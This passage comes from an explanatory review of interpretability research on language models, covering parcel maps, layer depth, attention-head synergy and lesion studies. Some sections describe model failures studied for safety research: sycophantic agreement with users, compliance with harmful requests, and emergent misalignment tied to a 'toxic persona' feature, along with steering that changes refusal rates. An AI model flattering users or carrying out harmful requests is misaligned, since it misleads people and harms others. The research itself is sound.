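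To test whether the parcels fit the levels, the researchers took the ten parcels most strongly linked to each capability, pooled them by level, and kept the most frequently recurring ones, up to 20 per level. They used an embedding model to compare each parcel's description with the descriptions of the four levels. Parcels resembled their own level more than the others, with average similarities of 0.541 for perception, 0.503 for representation and 0.452 for abstraction. The application parcels followed the same trend, but the researchers report significant differences only with representation and abstraction.

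The procedure comes close to guaranteeing this result. Suppose a parcel's description mentions social norms. Half of the parcel's link to ethical reasoning comes from the similarity between that description and the definition of ethical reasoning, which also mentions norms. Ethical reasoning is in the application level because its definition fits that level's description, which mentions norms too. The parcel will therefore resemble the application level whatever the model uses it for. The test would be much more informative if parcels were chosen by activity and steering, without text similarity.

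Sun and colleagues also found that higher levels draw on more varied parcels. They measured variety as one minus the average similarity between the descriptions of a level's parcels. From perception to application, variety rose from 0.406 to 0.466 in Gemma2-2B and from 0.400 to 0.454 in Llama-3.1-8B. The increase is small, and with only four levels, about one time in 16 a straight line would fit unrelated values as well as it fits the Gemma2-2B averages. The increase could also come from how the levels are defined. The application level groups story writing, fairness and ethics, so parcels chosen partly for resembling those definitions will have varied descriptions.

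The procedure guarantees less about the connections between parcels, because these come from the SAE weights rather than from descriptions. The researchers kept the strongest 10% of links, positive or negative, and counted each parcel's neighbours. Perception parcels averaged 62.7 neighbours in Gemma2-2B and 66.6 in Llama-3.1-8B, while application parcels averaged 34.8 and 32.0. Keeping 10% of the links among 270 parcels gives an overall average of 27 to 54 neighbours, depending on how many links run both ways. Perception parcels therefore have unusually many neighbours, but application parcels may have a typical number.

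Sun and colleagues interpret this as a connected lower level that supports the higher ones. But they ignored the direction of the links when they counted neighbours, so they would get the same count even if the perception parcels mostly received input from the others. Their data include directions, so they could check whether links run from lower to higher levels more often than the reverse. Parcel size may also affect the count, because averages over fewer pairs of features vary more, which makes small parcels more likely to have links in the top 10%.

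### Training on a simpler skill

The best evidence for the hierarchy comes from a separate experiment, in which Sun and colleagues trained small models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The models had the same design as Pythia, a family of open research models. The researchers started from random weights and wrote all the training text themselves, so they controlled which skills each model could learn.

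The study used short biographies of invented people, each with a name, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. It also used two kinds of question about these people. A one-hop question asks for a single fact, such as Carl Parker Hedinger's birth date. A two-hop question asks who was born on the same day as Carl Parker Hedinger, so the model has to find his birth date and then another person who shares it.

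The facts can come from the prompt or from training. In the *in-context* version, the prompt gives the birth dates, so a one-hop question only requires the model to find a date in the text. These one-hop questions stand for the perception level. In the *parametric* version, the prompt gives no dates, and the model has to recall them from training. One-hop questions here stand for representation, and two-hop questions in either version stand for abstraction. A mixed version requires facts from both sources.

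Some models trained only on two-hop questions, while others also trained on one-hop questions. The extra examples alone might have improved the second group, so the researchers gave the first group two or three times as many two-hop questions to match the total. Each set of questions had about 2 million examples. The researchers trained five models of each size in each condition, starting from different random seeds.

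One-hop training improved two-hop accuracy in every version, with t values for the difference of 5.90 to 26.17 for in-context questions and 6.67 to 9.08 for parametric ones. In the mixed version, models trained on both retrieval and recall did best, with t values of 14.60 to 42.80. These t values are far too large to be due to chance, but they do not measure how many more questions the models got right.

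The result is good evidence that practice on a simple skill can improve a harder skill more than the same amount of extra practice on the harder skill itself, as one would expect if the simple skill is a prerequisite. But the case is unusually favourable, because the two-hop questions contain the one-hop questions as steps, and few pairs of capabilities in the map are related so directly. The parametric comparison also depends on both groups having been trained on the biographies of the people in the test questions, since a model cannot reason from a birth date that was not in its training data.

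Two further conditions would strengthen the case. Some models could train on one-hop questions with and without extra two-hop practice, to test whether two-hop practice also helps with one-hop questions. Others could train on two-hop questions plus an equal number of unrelated simple questions, to test whether variety alone helps.

The experiment tests only whether abstraction builds on perception and on representation. It does not test whether representation builds on perception, or whether creativity and ethical reasoning build on abstraction. The researchers also did not map parcels in the small models, so the result cannot show that the parcels for retrieval in Gemma2-2B support those for reasoning.

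A skill that helps during training may also be unnecessary afterwards. To find out whether a finished model still needs retrieval in order to reason, researchers would have to ablate the parts for retrieval and test reasoning, then ablate the parts for reasoning and test retrieval. This is worth checking because the models that Han and colleagues tested reasoned almost as well without their top language neurons, even though grammar seems an obvious foundation for reasoning in words.

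### Stages of processing

Work on layer depth starts from the model's structure instead of a list of capabilities. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) removed single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in eight models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The altered models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token, except that removing the first layer ruined the predictions. In the middle layers, swapping two neighbours did less harm than removing one, so the exact order of the steps there can't matter much.

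From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages. In the earliest layers, attention heads attend mostly to nearby tokens and join fragments into words and names. The next layers build features of the text. Probes become much more accurate there, but the model makes little progress towards choosing a token. From about halfway, neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become common, and the model begins to settle on a prediction. In the last layers, neurons that lower the probability of unsuitable tokens outnumber those that raise probabilities. They call this a hypothesis and stress that the boundaries are fuzzy and several stages can overlap.

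These are stages in predicting a token, and every task goes through all of them. For both a sum and a moral dilemma, the model starts by joining word fragments and ends by choosing a word, so the order of the stages does not make arithmetic a lower-level capability than ethics.

Probing experiments with short phrases come closer to showing that layers are ordered by abstraction. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, probes were most accurate in layers 2 to 7 for a property of one object, such as whether an apple is edible. They were most accurate in layers 8 to 12 for a relation between two things, such as whether an animal would eat a certain food, and in layers 10 to 15 for analogies between two pairs.

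The order was less tidy in two 80-layer models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Probe accuracy on both relations and analogies peaked around layers 12 to 16, fell, and peaked again around layers 25 to 33. If accuracy tracks the level of abstraction, these models do not progress steadily from one level to the next. But the layer where accuracy peaks may also depend on distance in the text. When about a hundred words of filler followed the phrases, and the probes read the activations at the end of the filler, even the properties of single objects were easiest to read in later layers. These experiments were informal and used only probes, not interventions.

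### Synergy in the middle layers

Another way to look for higher processing is to ask where a model combines information. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain the mathematics behind this approach. If A and B are the activities of two heads and Y is something they help to predict, then the information that they jointly carry about Y has four parts:

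I(A, B; Y) = redundancy + unique to A + unique to B + synergy

Redundancy is information that either head supplies alone, and synergy is information that only the two together supply. Suppose heads A and B each output 0 or 1, independently and at random, and Y is 1 when the outputs differ and 0 otherwise. Neither output alone gives any information about Y, but together they determine it, so the whole bit is synergy. If the two outputs were always the same and Y equaled them, the whole bit would be redundancy.

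In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) applied this to models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Each model wrote 100-token answers to prompts that ranged from correcting grammar to imagining life under water. At every token, the researchers recorded the length of each head's output vector as a measure of how strongly the head was acting. (In the DeepSeek model, they used experts instead of heads.) For every pair of heads, they calculated how much of the information about the pair's next values was synergistic and how much was redundant. They then averaged each head's scores over all its pairs, ranked the heads by each average, and subtracted one rank from the other.

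In all four families, the middle layers were the most synergistic and the early and late layers the most redundant. In Pythia-1B, analysed at several points in training, the pattern was absent at the start and appeared gradually, so it comes from learning and not from the transformer design.

The scores depend on how one defines redundancy, because the ordinary measures of information provide three equations for the four unknown parts. The usual solution, which Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues adopt, is to set redundancy to the smaller of the amounts that the two heads supply alone. This can produce synergy where nothing has been combined. If A supplies one bit about Y and B supplies a different, unrelated bit, the rule gives one bit of redundancy, nothing unique to either head, and one bit of synergy. Two unrelated heads that each predict only their own next value fit this description, so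 some of the measured synergy may come from heads that don't interact. Riedl and Rosas caution that the rule is standard only for variables that follow a bell curve. They also point out that the scores cover pairs, and so leave out information that three or more heads carry only jointly. (Rosas is an author of both papers.)

Interventions provide evidence beyond the scores. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues added random noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy fell much more than when they added noise to random heads, and it fell least when they added noise to the most redundant heads. They also trained a small mathematical model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, updating only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the synergistic half worked best. Over five runs, its advantage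 was about 1.4 standard deviations over a random half and 5.0 over the redundant half. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

These experiments show that the synergistic heads matter for mathematics, but synergy may not be the reason. These heads are mostly in the middle layers, so comparing them with redundant heads also largely compares middle layers with outer ones. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layer would separate the effect of synergy from that of layer position. Another useful check would be whether the redundant group includes the universal heads that Bair and colleagues found in the first two layers, since mathematics needs those heads too.

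*Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) repeats much of this analysis on word problems and locates the synergistic region of Qwen3-8B in layers 11 to 23. It also reports that synergistic and redundant heads form separate groups on hard science questions but mix on easy ones, and concludes that the model differentiates only when a task requires it. This is hard to reconcile with the January study, where the pattern appeared with prompts as simple as correcting one verb. The reported performance loss from ablation, up to 400%, is also hard to interpret. It cannot refer to accuracy, which cannot fall by more than 100%.

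Even if the middle layers combine more information, that does not show which capabilities they combine. A pair of attention heads could be synergistic because it joins a noun to its adjective or because it joins two steps of a proof.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solved problems by building later steps on earlier ones, layer by layer, then problems with more steps should use deeper layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this, mainly in Llama-3.1-70B. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what each later layer added to the residual stream:

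effect = length of the change in the later layer's contribution / length of its normal contribution

If a layer normally adds a vector of length 10, and skipping an earlier layer changes that vector by a vector of length 3, the effect is 0.3. Skipping layers in the first half of the model had large effects on the layers that followed. Skipping layers in the second half affected later layers much less, although it still altered the model's prediction. When the researchers skipped a second-half layer only at earlier tokens, the processing of later tokens hardly changed, except with a few layers at the very top. The second half therefore seems mostly to refine the choice of the current token, as in the later stages that Lad and colleagues propose, rather than produce results that the model reuses.

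Csordás and colleagues then calculated the average depth of the layers that mattered, weighting each layer by its effect on later tokens. This average did not increase with the difficulty of MATH problems or with the number of hops in questions that chain several facts. In individual sums, the numbers needed for later steps stayed important up to the same middle layers as the other numbers.

They also compared a shallower Qwen model with a deeper one by training linear maps from one model's layers to the other's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. The deeper model therefore seems to spread similar processing over more, smaller steps. If it used its extra layers for new kinds of processing, its last layers should have had no good match in the shallower model.

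This is the strongest evidence against a hierarchy in which more complex capabilities sit in deeper layers, but it does not rule out that models sometimes build one result on another, as the model did in Arora and colleagues' task with cities and state capitals. A model could take both steps within the first half of its layers, and an average over many layers might not show the difference. When a solution is written out, the model can also take one step per sentence and read earlier results from the text, so it needs less depth.

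Layer removal suggests that mathematics depends on depth more than factual questions do. Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on MMLU but harmed mathematics. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues explain that middle layers look dispensable only on tasks that require little combining of information. This explanation fits their noise experiment, but they tested accuracy only on mathematics. Disturbing the same heads and measuring accuracy on MMLU would show whether simple recall survives.

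## Can hallucination, bias, refusal failure and sycophancy be traced to particular parcels?

If a map of parcels is accurate, it should help to explain a model's mistakes as well as its abilities. Sun and colleagues tested this on four kinds of failure, which they call pathologies: hallucination (stating something false that sounds plausible), social bias (judging people by the group they belong to), refusal failure (carrying out a harmful request) and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy). They compared failed answers with normal ones, trained detectors on the differences, and steered the models to reduce the failures.

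### From failed answers to a signature

For each kind of failure, Sun and colleagues had a model answer a set of questions and sorted the answers into normal and failed. They recorded the activity of every parcel on the tokens of each answer and averaged it. To estimate the activity of a capability, they took a weighted sum over the parcels linked to it. They also measured the coupling between parcels, which is high when two parcels rise and fall on the same tokens. The signature of a failure is a set of differences:

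difference = average over normal answers − average over failed answers

If a parcel's activity averages 120 on truthful answers and 72 on hallucinated ones, its difference is +48.

To build a detector, they select up to ten parcels that are more active in normal answers and ten that are more active in failed ones. They select capabilities the same way. For both parcels and capabilities, they also take the 25 largest coupling differences in each direction. They reduce each answer to 12 numbers. Four are the total activity of the selected parcels and capabilities. Four measure how far the couplings depart from those of a typical normal answer. For example, if a coupling that should be strong averages 0.6 in normal answers and is 0.2 in a new one, it adds 0.4 to the mismatch. The last four compare the whole answer with the average normal answer and the average failed one.

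A logistic regression turns the 12 numbers into a probability of failure. In five-fold cross-validation, the researchers split the answers into five parts and test each part with a detector built from the other four, so the signature used to classify an answer is chosen without that answer.

For steering, they strengthen the three parcels with the largest significant positive differences and suppress the three with the largest negative ones. The amount for each parcel is

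α = 0.3 × tanh(difference / 80)

The tanh function keeps α between −0.3 and 0.3 however large the difference is. A difference of 48 gives an α of about 0.16. The researchers multiply α by an overall strength, which they choose using separate questions.

### Two signatures for hallucination

On TruthfulQA, the most familiar answer is often a misconception. In Gemma2-2B, truthful answers had more activity in the parcels "Binary Fact-Check" (a difference of 47.8) and "Outcome Detection" (21.1), and in the capabilities of verification and judgment. Hallucinated answers had more activity in the parcels "Country Identification" (39.3) and "Celebrity Knowledge Retrieval" (29.7). Sun and colleagues conclude that when the model hallucinates, it retrieves a familiar association and doesn't check it enough.

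The pattern was different on NQ-Open, which consists of direct factual questions without misleading premises. Truthful answers had more activity in "Country Identification" (39.7) and "Geographic Retrieval" (22.6), while hallucinated ones had more in "Real-Name and Role Retrieval" (22.1). Because some retrieval parcels were active in both groups, the researchers conclude that the retrieval systems failed to work together. "Country Identification" was more active for truthful answers in this dataset but for hallucinated ones in the other. However, the atlas has two parcels with that name, so these results may refer to different parcels.

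On TruthfulQA, the evidence for too little checking is weaker than the evidence for too much retrieval. The P values are 0.0068 for "Binary Fact-Check" and 0.038 for "Outcome Detection". Among 270 parcels, chance alone would produce about two values as low as the first and ten as low as the second, and Sun and colleagues specify no correction for testing so many parcels. The P value for "Celebrity Knowledge Retrieval" is about two in a billion, which is too low to attribute to chance.

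The problem is worse for couplings, because 270 parcels form 36,315 pairs. The researchers cite the coupling between "Veracity-Check Module" and "Affirmation Detector" as one sign of checking, but its P value is 0.0087. Chance would produce over 300 pairs with P values that low, or about 30 if the researchers considered only a tenth of the pairs.

The result for verification and judgment is also partly circular. Sun and colleagues linked parcels to these capabilities using TruthfulQA's own correct answers, so parcels that respond to such answers count towards "verification". Those parcels would be more active in truthful answers even if the model checked nothing.

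The wording of the answers could explain much of the rest. A truthful reply to a question about a misconception often begins with "No", and a parcel called "Binary Fact-Check" would respond to that kind of text. Suppose that, on NQ-Open, Gemma2-2B is better at naming countries than at naming actors in minor roles. Its truthful answers will then contain more countries and its hallucinated answers more people's names, so the parcels for countries and names will differ between the two sets of answers however well the retrieval systems work together.

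The sign of one NQ-Open coupling also seems to conflict with its description. Sun and colleagues describe the link between "Internal Geopolitical-Trivia Retrieval" and "Wikipedia Fact Retrieval" as weakened in hallucinated answers, but they report a difference of −0.74, which by their convention means the coupling was higher in those answers. The description could still be right if the two parcels were negatively correlated in truthful answers and less so in hallucinated ones.

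Comparing true and false answers to the same question would remove the effect of subject matter. Recording activity at the last token of the question, before the model starts its answer, would remove the effect of the answer's wording.

### Bias, refusal failure and sycophancy

For bias, Sun and colleagues used BBQ, a set of short scenes about people from different social groups. The model usually chooses between two of the people and an option such as "can't be determined", which is often the fair choice because the scene does not settle the question. In scenes about disability, fair answers activated "Duality Coordination" (187.2) and "Universal Claim Processor" (112.0) much more than biased answers did. Biased answers activated "Medical Disease Knowledge" (55.6) and "Demographic Comparison" (47.5) more. The researchers conclude that the model treats a person's disability as evidence about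 other things. That is plausible, but an answer that names a disabled person would activate a disease parcel more than "can't be determined" would, even without such reasoning.

The couplings for bias are implausibly large. Sun and colleagues put correlations through a standard transformation that turns 0.5 into 0.55 and 0.99 into 2.65. The largest difference they report between groups is 8.68, so at least one group's average must have a magnitude of 4.34 or more, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.999 in magnitude. Very short answers are the likely cause. If an answer has only two tokens, any two parcels whose activity changes from the first token to the second are perfectly correlated, because a straight line always fits two points.

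Sun and colleagues tested refusal failure with AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. Successful refusals had more activity in "Legal-Moral Evaluation" (105.5) and a parcel for privacy and refusal, while failures had more in "Concrete Action Processing". Refusals also had stronger coupling between "Negative-Motivation Detector" and "Negation and Self-Reference". Sun and colleagues interpret this as a shift from control to execution, in which the model detects that a request is harmful but carries it out anyway. However, the differences may reflect the wording of the answers, since "I cannot" combines a negation with a self-reference, and an answer that complies will usually describe concrete actions. The model they tested, Gemma2-2B, is also a base model with no training to follow or refuse instructions, so its failures may not mean that any control has broken down.

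The differences for sycophancy were much smaller. In one test, users ask for feedback on an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution and may mention that they wrote it or like it. Independent answers had more activity in "Social Norm Reasoning" (14.0) and "Legal-Moral Evaluation" (4.5). Sycophantic answers had more in "Uncertainty Clarification Module" (12.7) and, more surprisingly, "Mathematical Reasoning Core" (7.5). Sun and colleagues infer that the model's independent judgment weakens while its reasoning stays intact. But the mathematical parcel would also be more active in sycophantic answers if the model flattered users more often about mathematics than about poems.

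### Failures of representation and failures of control

Sun and colleagues divide the four failures into two groups. They argue that hallucination and bias occur when the model selects or combines information wrongly, while refusal failure and sycophancy occur when it has the right information but fails to regulate how it uses it.

To test this, they had a language model classify each parcel and capability from its description as related to belief, control, or neither. They left out the mixed and neutral ones and compared the size of the activity differences in the other two groups. As predicted, hallucination and bias changed belief-related parcels more, while refusal failure and sycophancy changed control-related parcels more. The capabilities showed the same tendency, but for refusal failure and sycophancy it was not statistically significant.

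The parcel result may partly reflect the content of the answers. Refusals often mention laws, harm and what the model will not do. Parcels that respond to such text have descriptions that sound like control, and their activity will differ between refusals and other answers whatever causes the model to refuse.

The grouping is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' own explanation of hallucinations on TruthfulQA. They attribute these to weak "evaluative control" over misleading associations, which sounds more like a failure of control than of representation.

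### What the detectors detect

Averaged over six datasets, the hallucination detector had an AUROC of 0.681 in Gemma2-2B and 0.840 in Gemma2-9B-IT. In the smaller model, it therefore puts about a third of all pairs of a hallucinated and a truthful answer in the wrong order. The refusal-failure detector averaged 0.992 and 0.990. Sun and colleagues compared their detectors with several simpler methods, and some of the results show how much the advantage varies:

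| Failure and test | Model | Parcel detector | Best simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, NQ-Open | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.691 | 0.673 (agreement among repeated answers) |
| Hallucination, TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.663 | 0.632 (ordinary probe) |
| Bias, four BBQ subsets | Gemma2-2B | 1.000 | 0.999 (ordinary probe) |
| Bias, four BBQ subsets | Gemma2-9B-IT | 0.992 | 0.991 (ordinary probe) |
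| Refusal failure, AdvBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.984 | 0.852 (how improbable the text is) |
| Sycophancy, factual questions | Gemma2-2B | 0.685 | 0.651 (agreement among repeated answers) |
| Sycophancy, factual questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.642 | 0.675 (attention to the user's opinion) |

The parcels detect bias barely better than an ordinary probe does. Both are nearly perfect, probably because the task is easy. The detectors process finished answers, and an answer that picks out a person is easy to tell from one that says the question has no clear answer.

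The same applies to refusals, which tend to use a few stock phrases. None of the three simpler methods in that comparison checks for those phrases or probes the model's activations over the whole answer, so the large advantage is little evidence about parcels specifically. A classifier given only the answer's text would be a better comparison. If it also reached 0.99, the result would show that refusals are easy to recognise, not that the signature captures their cause.

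Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a classifier of completed answers, not a monitor that could warn of a failure in advance. The modest scores for hallucination are more informative, because no stock phrase marks an answer as false. The parcels seem to carry some information about truthfulness, but in Llama-3.1-8B it is not much more than simpler methods obtain.

### What steering adds

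Steering had its largest effect on refusals. In Gemma2-2B, the share of AdvBench requests that the model refused rose from 38.3% to 98.6%. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 72.4% to 79.8%, and on a broader set of harmful requests, JBB-Behaviors, from 23.2% to 30.2%. These are the results for bias and sycophancy, in per cent:

| Measure | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B-IT | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair answers, age | 58.3 → 90.1 | 80.8 → 81.6 | 69.2 → 68.8 |
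| Fair answers, disability | 56.2 → 88.8 | 88.4 → 84.8 | 50.1 → 54.3 |
| Fair answers, gender | 58.2 → 93.7 | 88.9 → 88.5 | 70.6 → 72.8 |
| Fair answers, nationality | 60.4 → 65.6 | 89.6 → 91.6 | 71.5 → 71.6 |
| Sycophantic answers, factual questions | 28.4 → 26.4 | 20.2 → 18.0 | 26.4 → 25.3 |
| Sycophantic answers, feedback | 59.1 → 57.3 | 63.2 → 60.9 | 64.4 → 61.9 |

Steering raised average fairness in Gemma2-2B from 58.3% to 84.5%. Fairness hardly changed in the other two models, and in Gemma2-9B-IT it fell by 3.6 points on the disability questions. Sun and colleagues suggest that steering helps only where a lot of bias remains. But Llama-3.1-8B gave fair answers to only 50.1% of the disability questions, and steering raised that by just 4.2 points.

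Even the large effects do not confirm the diagnosis. Suppose a parcel is active whenever the model writes a refusal, for whatever reason. Its activity will differ between refusals and failures, and adding its direction will make the model refuse more often, whether or not weak control caused the failures. Both refusal datasets contain only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%, and the scores don't measure whether the steered model also refuses harmless requests. Similarly, a model that always chose "can't be determined" would look fair in any scene that leaves the question open, so researchers should also test steering on scenes that state the answer.

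The gains on hallucination are smaller but harder to explain this way, because no single phrase makes a factual answer correct. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised the share of correct answers from 42.9% to 46.1% on NQ-Open and from 78.6% to 84.7% on a set of medical questions. To show that these gains depend on the signature, the researchers would need to get smaller gains from steering six random parcels of similar size and from steering six parcels selected for a different failure.

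*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) shows why it matters to test an intervention on correct answers too. It examines a much simpler failure, in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign in an otherwise correct mathematical solution. In all five models steered, layers in roughly the last quarter of the network usually determined the sign. In Llama-3.3-70B, subtracting a single direction turned 13 of 14 wrong minus signs into plus signs on a set of calculus problems. It also broke correct minus signs, but left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged. The direction therefore controls whether the model writes a minus sign, not whether it makes a mistake.

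Agarwal and colleagues also found that steering can fail to correct an error even when its source is well located. The intervention flipped between 4% and 93% of errors, depending on the model and task. It flipped almost none in Phi-4, where about 15 layers contributed to the same sign and the model's choice led the alternative by a wide margin. Weak steering results, such as those for sycophancy, therefore do not prove that Sun and colleagues chose the wrong parcels.

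### Neurons that predict hallucination

Other researchers have looked for the sources of these failures without a map of the whole model. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, asked six models each trivia question ten times and kept only the questions that a model got right every time or wrong every time. For each feed-forward neuron, they computed

contribution = length of the vector the neuron adds / length of its block's total output

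They then trained a classifier to recognise hallucinated answers from these contributions, with a lasso penalty to keep most of the weights at zero. The neurons with positive weights are the "H-neurons". In Gemma-3-4B, about 35 of the 348,160 neurons were H-neurons. Using them, the classifier labelled 76.9% of answers correctly, compared with 62.0% using the same number of random neurons. Its accuracy across the six models ranged from 70.1% to 83.6%. The classifier mostly also worked on biomedical questions and on questions about things that do not exist, although in Llama-3.1-8B its accuracy on questions about nonexistent things was 43.1%, which is worse than guessing.

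Gao and colleagues also scaled the neurons' activity up and down. When they scaled it down, the models were generally less likely to accept a false premise, abandon a correct answer when the user objected, or follow a harmful instruction. The researchers conclude that the neurons drive a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result, because a model with this tendency will answer a question even when it lacks the information. If this is right, the neurons don't fit the division between representation and control, because they affect failures from both groups.

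One weakness of the study is that its correct and hallucinated answers come from different questions. Questions that a model always gets wrong are probably about more obscure subjects, so some of the neurons may respond to obscurity.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma-3-4B and a medical version of the same model. Detection still worked well in the general model, with an AUROC of 0.811 on trivia using nine neurons and 0.974 on biomedical questions using eight. But 19 of the 22 neurons selected across three question sets had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, this kind of classifier tends to pick one more or less arbitrarily. No neuron was selected for all three question sets.

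The intervention by Cavus and colleagues gives little support to the idea that these neurons cause hallucination. Setting the nine neurons to zero lowered trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while doing the same to random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. They regard the statistically significant drop as confirmation that the nine neurons have a causal effect, but more than half of it also occurred with the random neurons, and removing the cause of hallucination should not make answers less accurate. The model may have guessed less and admitted ignorance more, as the compliance account predicts, but the researchers counted refusals to answer as errors, so their accuracy figures cannot show whether it did.

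### Features that change when a model goes wrong

Further training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or obviously wrong advice, can also make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for SAE features behind this change in OpenAI's GPT-4o and identified ten that could raise or lower the rate of misaligned answers. The change in activity of just one of them, a "toxic persona" feature, separated all the misaligned versions of the model from the aligned ones.

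Steering can also suppress bad behaviour by making the text incoherent. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), a follow-up on other models, therefore measures incoherence alongside misalignment and selects steering strengths at which no more than 10% of answers are incoherent. The same check would be useful in experiments on parcels.

### Heads that carry the user's opinion

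The most convincing attempt to locate one of the four failures concerns sycophancy. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) used probes to find heads whose activity predicts sycophantic answers, then steered the model along the probes' directions. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) later used activation patching in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* to establish which heads carry the user's opinion and which select the answer.

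They chose multiple-choice science questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers correctly unless the user first suggests a wrong answer, as in "I believe the answer is (B)". They then copied activity from the run without the opinion into the run with it, at the last token before the answer. Copying the residual stream began to restore the correct answer from about layer 12, so something about the opinion must reach this position several layers before the model selects its answer at layer 17.

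A head that affects the answer here might only help the model choose a letter. To check for this, Chen and colleagues wrote a third version of each question with no user opinion and swapped the letters of the correct answer and a wrong one. The model's answer should then change from, say, D to B because B is now correct. Heads in layers 17 and above mattered both for this change and for the change caused by a user's opinion. A small group of earlier heads mattered mainly when the user had stated an opinion.

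On questions that the model had originally answered sycophantically, patching four of these earlier heads reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. Switching off a single head raised accuracy by up to 44 percentage points on questions accompanied by a wrong opinion, and lowered it by at most 6 points on questions without one. In a Mistral and a Gemma model, the opinion was spread over more heads.

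This design avoids most of the problems with the parcel signatures. The two prompts differ only in the stated opinion, the researchers measure activity before the model has written its answer, and they check what the intervention does to normal performance. The result also makes it harder to classify sycophancy as a failure of control, because in this account it starts when information about the user's preference enters the model's search for the answer.

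The heads respond to more than a repeated letter. Eight of the top ten were the same when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, and when the questions had no answer options. Seven of the top ten were also the same in the base model, before instruction training, but the instruction-trained model's top ten had less than half as much effect there.

When the user merely asked "Are you sure?", only four of the top ten heads were the same. Several of the others encoded the model's original, correct answer, which suggests that they suppress it. Giving in to a stated opinion and giving in to doubt therefore seem to be partly different forms of sycophancy. Sun and colleagues' factual questions include both kinds of pressure, so their signature averages over the two. This may be one reason steering changed so few answers.

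## How far does the organisation resemble that of the human brain?

A stroke that damages the brain's language areas often causes aphasia, a partial or complete loss of the ability to speak or understand. The symptoms tend to occur in recognisable groups. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and little grammar but understand much of what they hear, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. If a language model were organised like the brain, damage to it might produce similar groups of symptoms. The model's activity might also help predict the brain activity of someone hearing the same words.

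### Damage without a target

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models of about a billion parameters each and recorded whatever symptoms appeared. Each lesion zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix of one layer. The damaged models then described scenes, answered questions about words and sentences, and repeated phrases. The 2,528 lesions produced 112,426 outputs. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored these outputs with the Text Aphasia Battery, a checklist of symptoms that can appear in writing. It also scored 5,000 transcripts of speech from people with aphasia and 1,000 from people without it.

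Every symptom on the checklist appeared in the damaged models, but the proportions were very different. These are the average rates of the symptoms in each category, in per cent:

| Category | Human transcripts | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 17.6 | 4.4 |
| Grammar | 18.5 | 1.1 |
| Fluency | 13.9 | 1.4 |
| Sounds of words | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| Repetition, stock phrases, straying off topic | 15.1 | 32.3 |

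Trouble finding words, one of the most common symptoms of aphasia, appeared in 22.2% of the transcripts and 0.3% of the model outputs. The models' low rates could mean that many lesions were mild, but the mix of symptoms also differed from that in the transcripts. Model outputs with at least one symptom mostly repeated themselves or lost the topic.

Some of this gap comes from the method. The models always chose the most probable next token, which encourages loops. In one model, the loops caused by damage to one type of matrix disappeared when the researchers sampled tokens instead and penalised repetition. The transcripts record speech, in which even healthy people hesitate and start again, whereas models learn mostly from written text.

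The method less easily explains the difference in how symptoms combine. Speech and language experts labelled 306 of the human texts and 255 of the model texts. In the human texts, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together, compared with three pairs in the model texts. The model texts showed symptoms of aphasia, but none fitted the definition of a classical type, whereas 50 human texts did.

Feed-forward damage led to more vague, formulaic or off-topic text than attention damage, which Roll and colleagues describe as more harmful to fluency and the sounds of words. The differences are small, averaging a few percentage points at most for any symptom. Of the eight symptoms that feed-forward damage increased most, only two remained significant after correction for multiple tests. One of these was false starts, a fluency problem, which does not fit the description well. Replacing weights with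 averages instead of zeros gave similar results. But engineers build the division between attention and feed-forward blocks into every layer, so a difference between them is not evidence of regions that emerged during training.

The location of the damage had a clearer effect. Problems with grammar and meaning came mainly from damage to early layers, and problems with fluency and sounds came mainly from damage to layers a little over halfway through the model. Damage in the last 30% of layers had almost no effect. In a larger model with 7 billion parameters, removing a component from a single layer caused no detectable symptoms.

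### Damage chosen to match a type of aphasia

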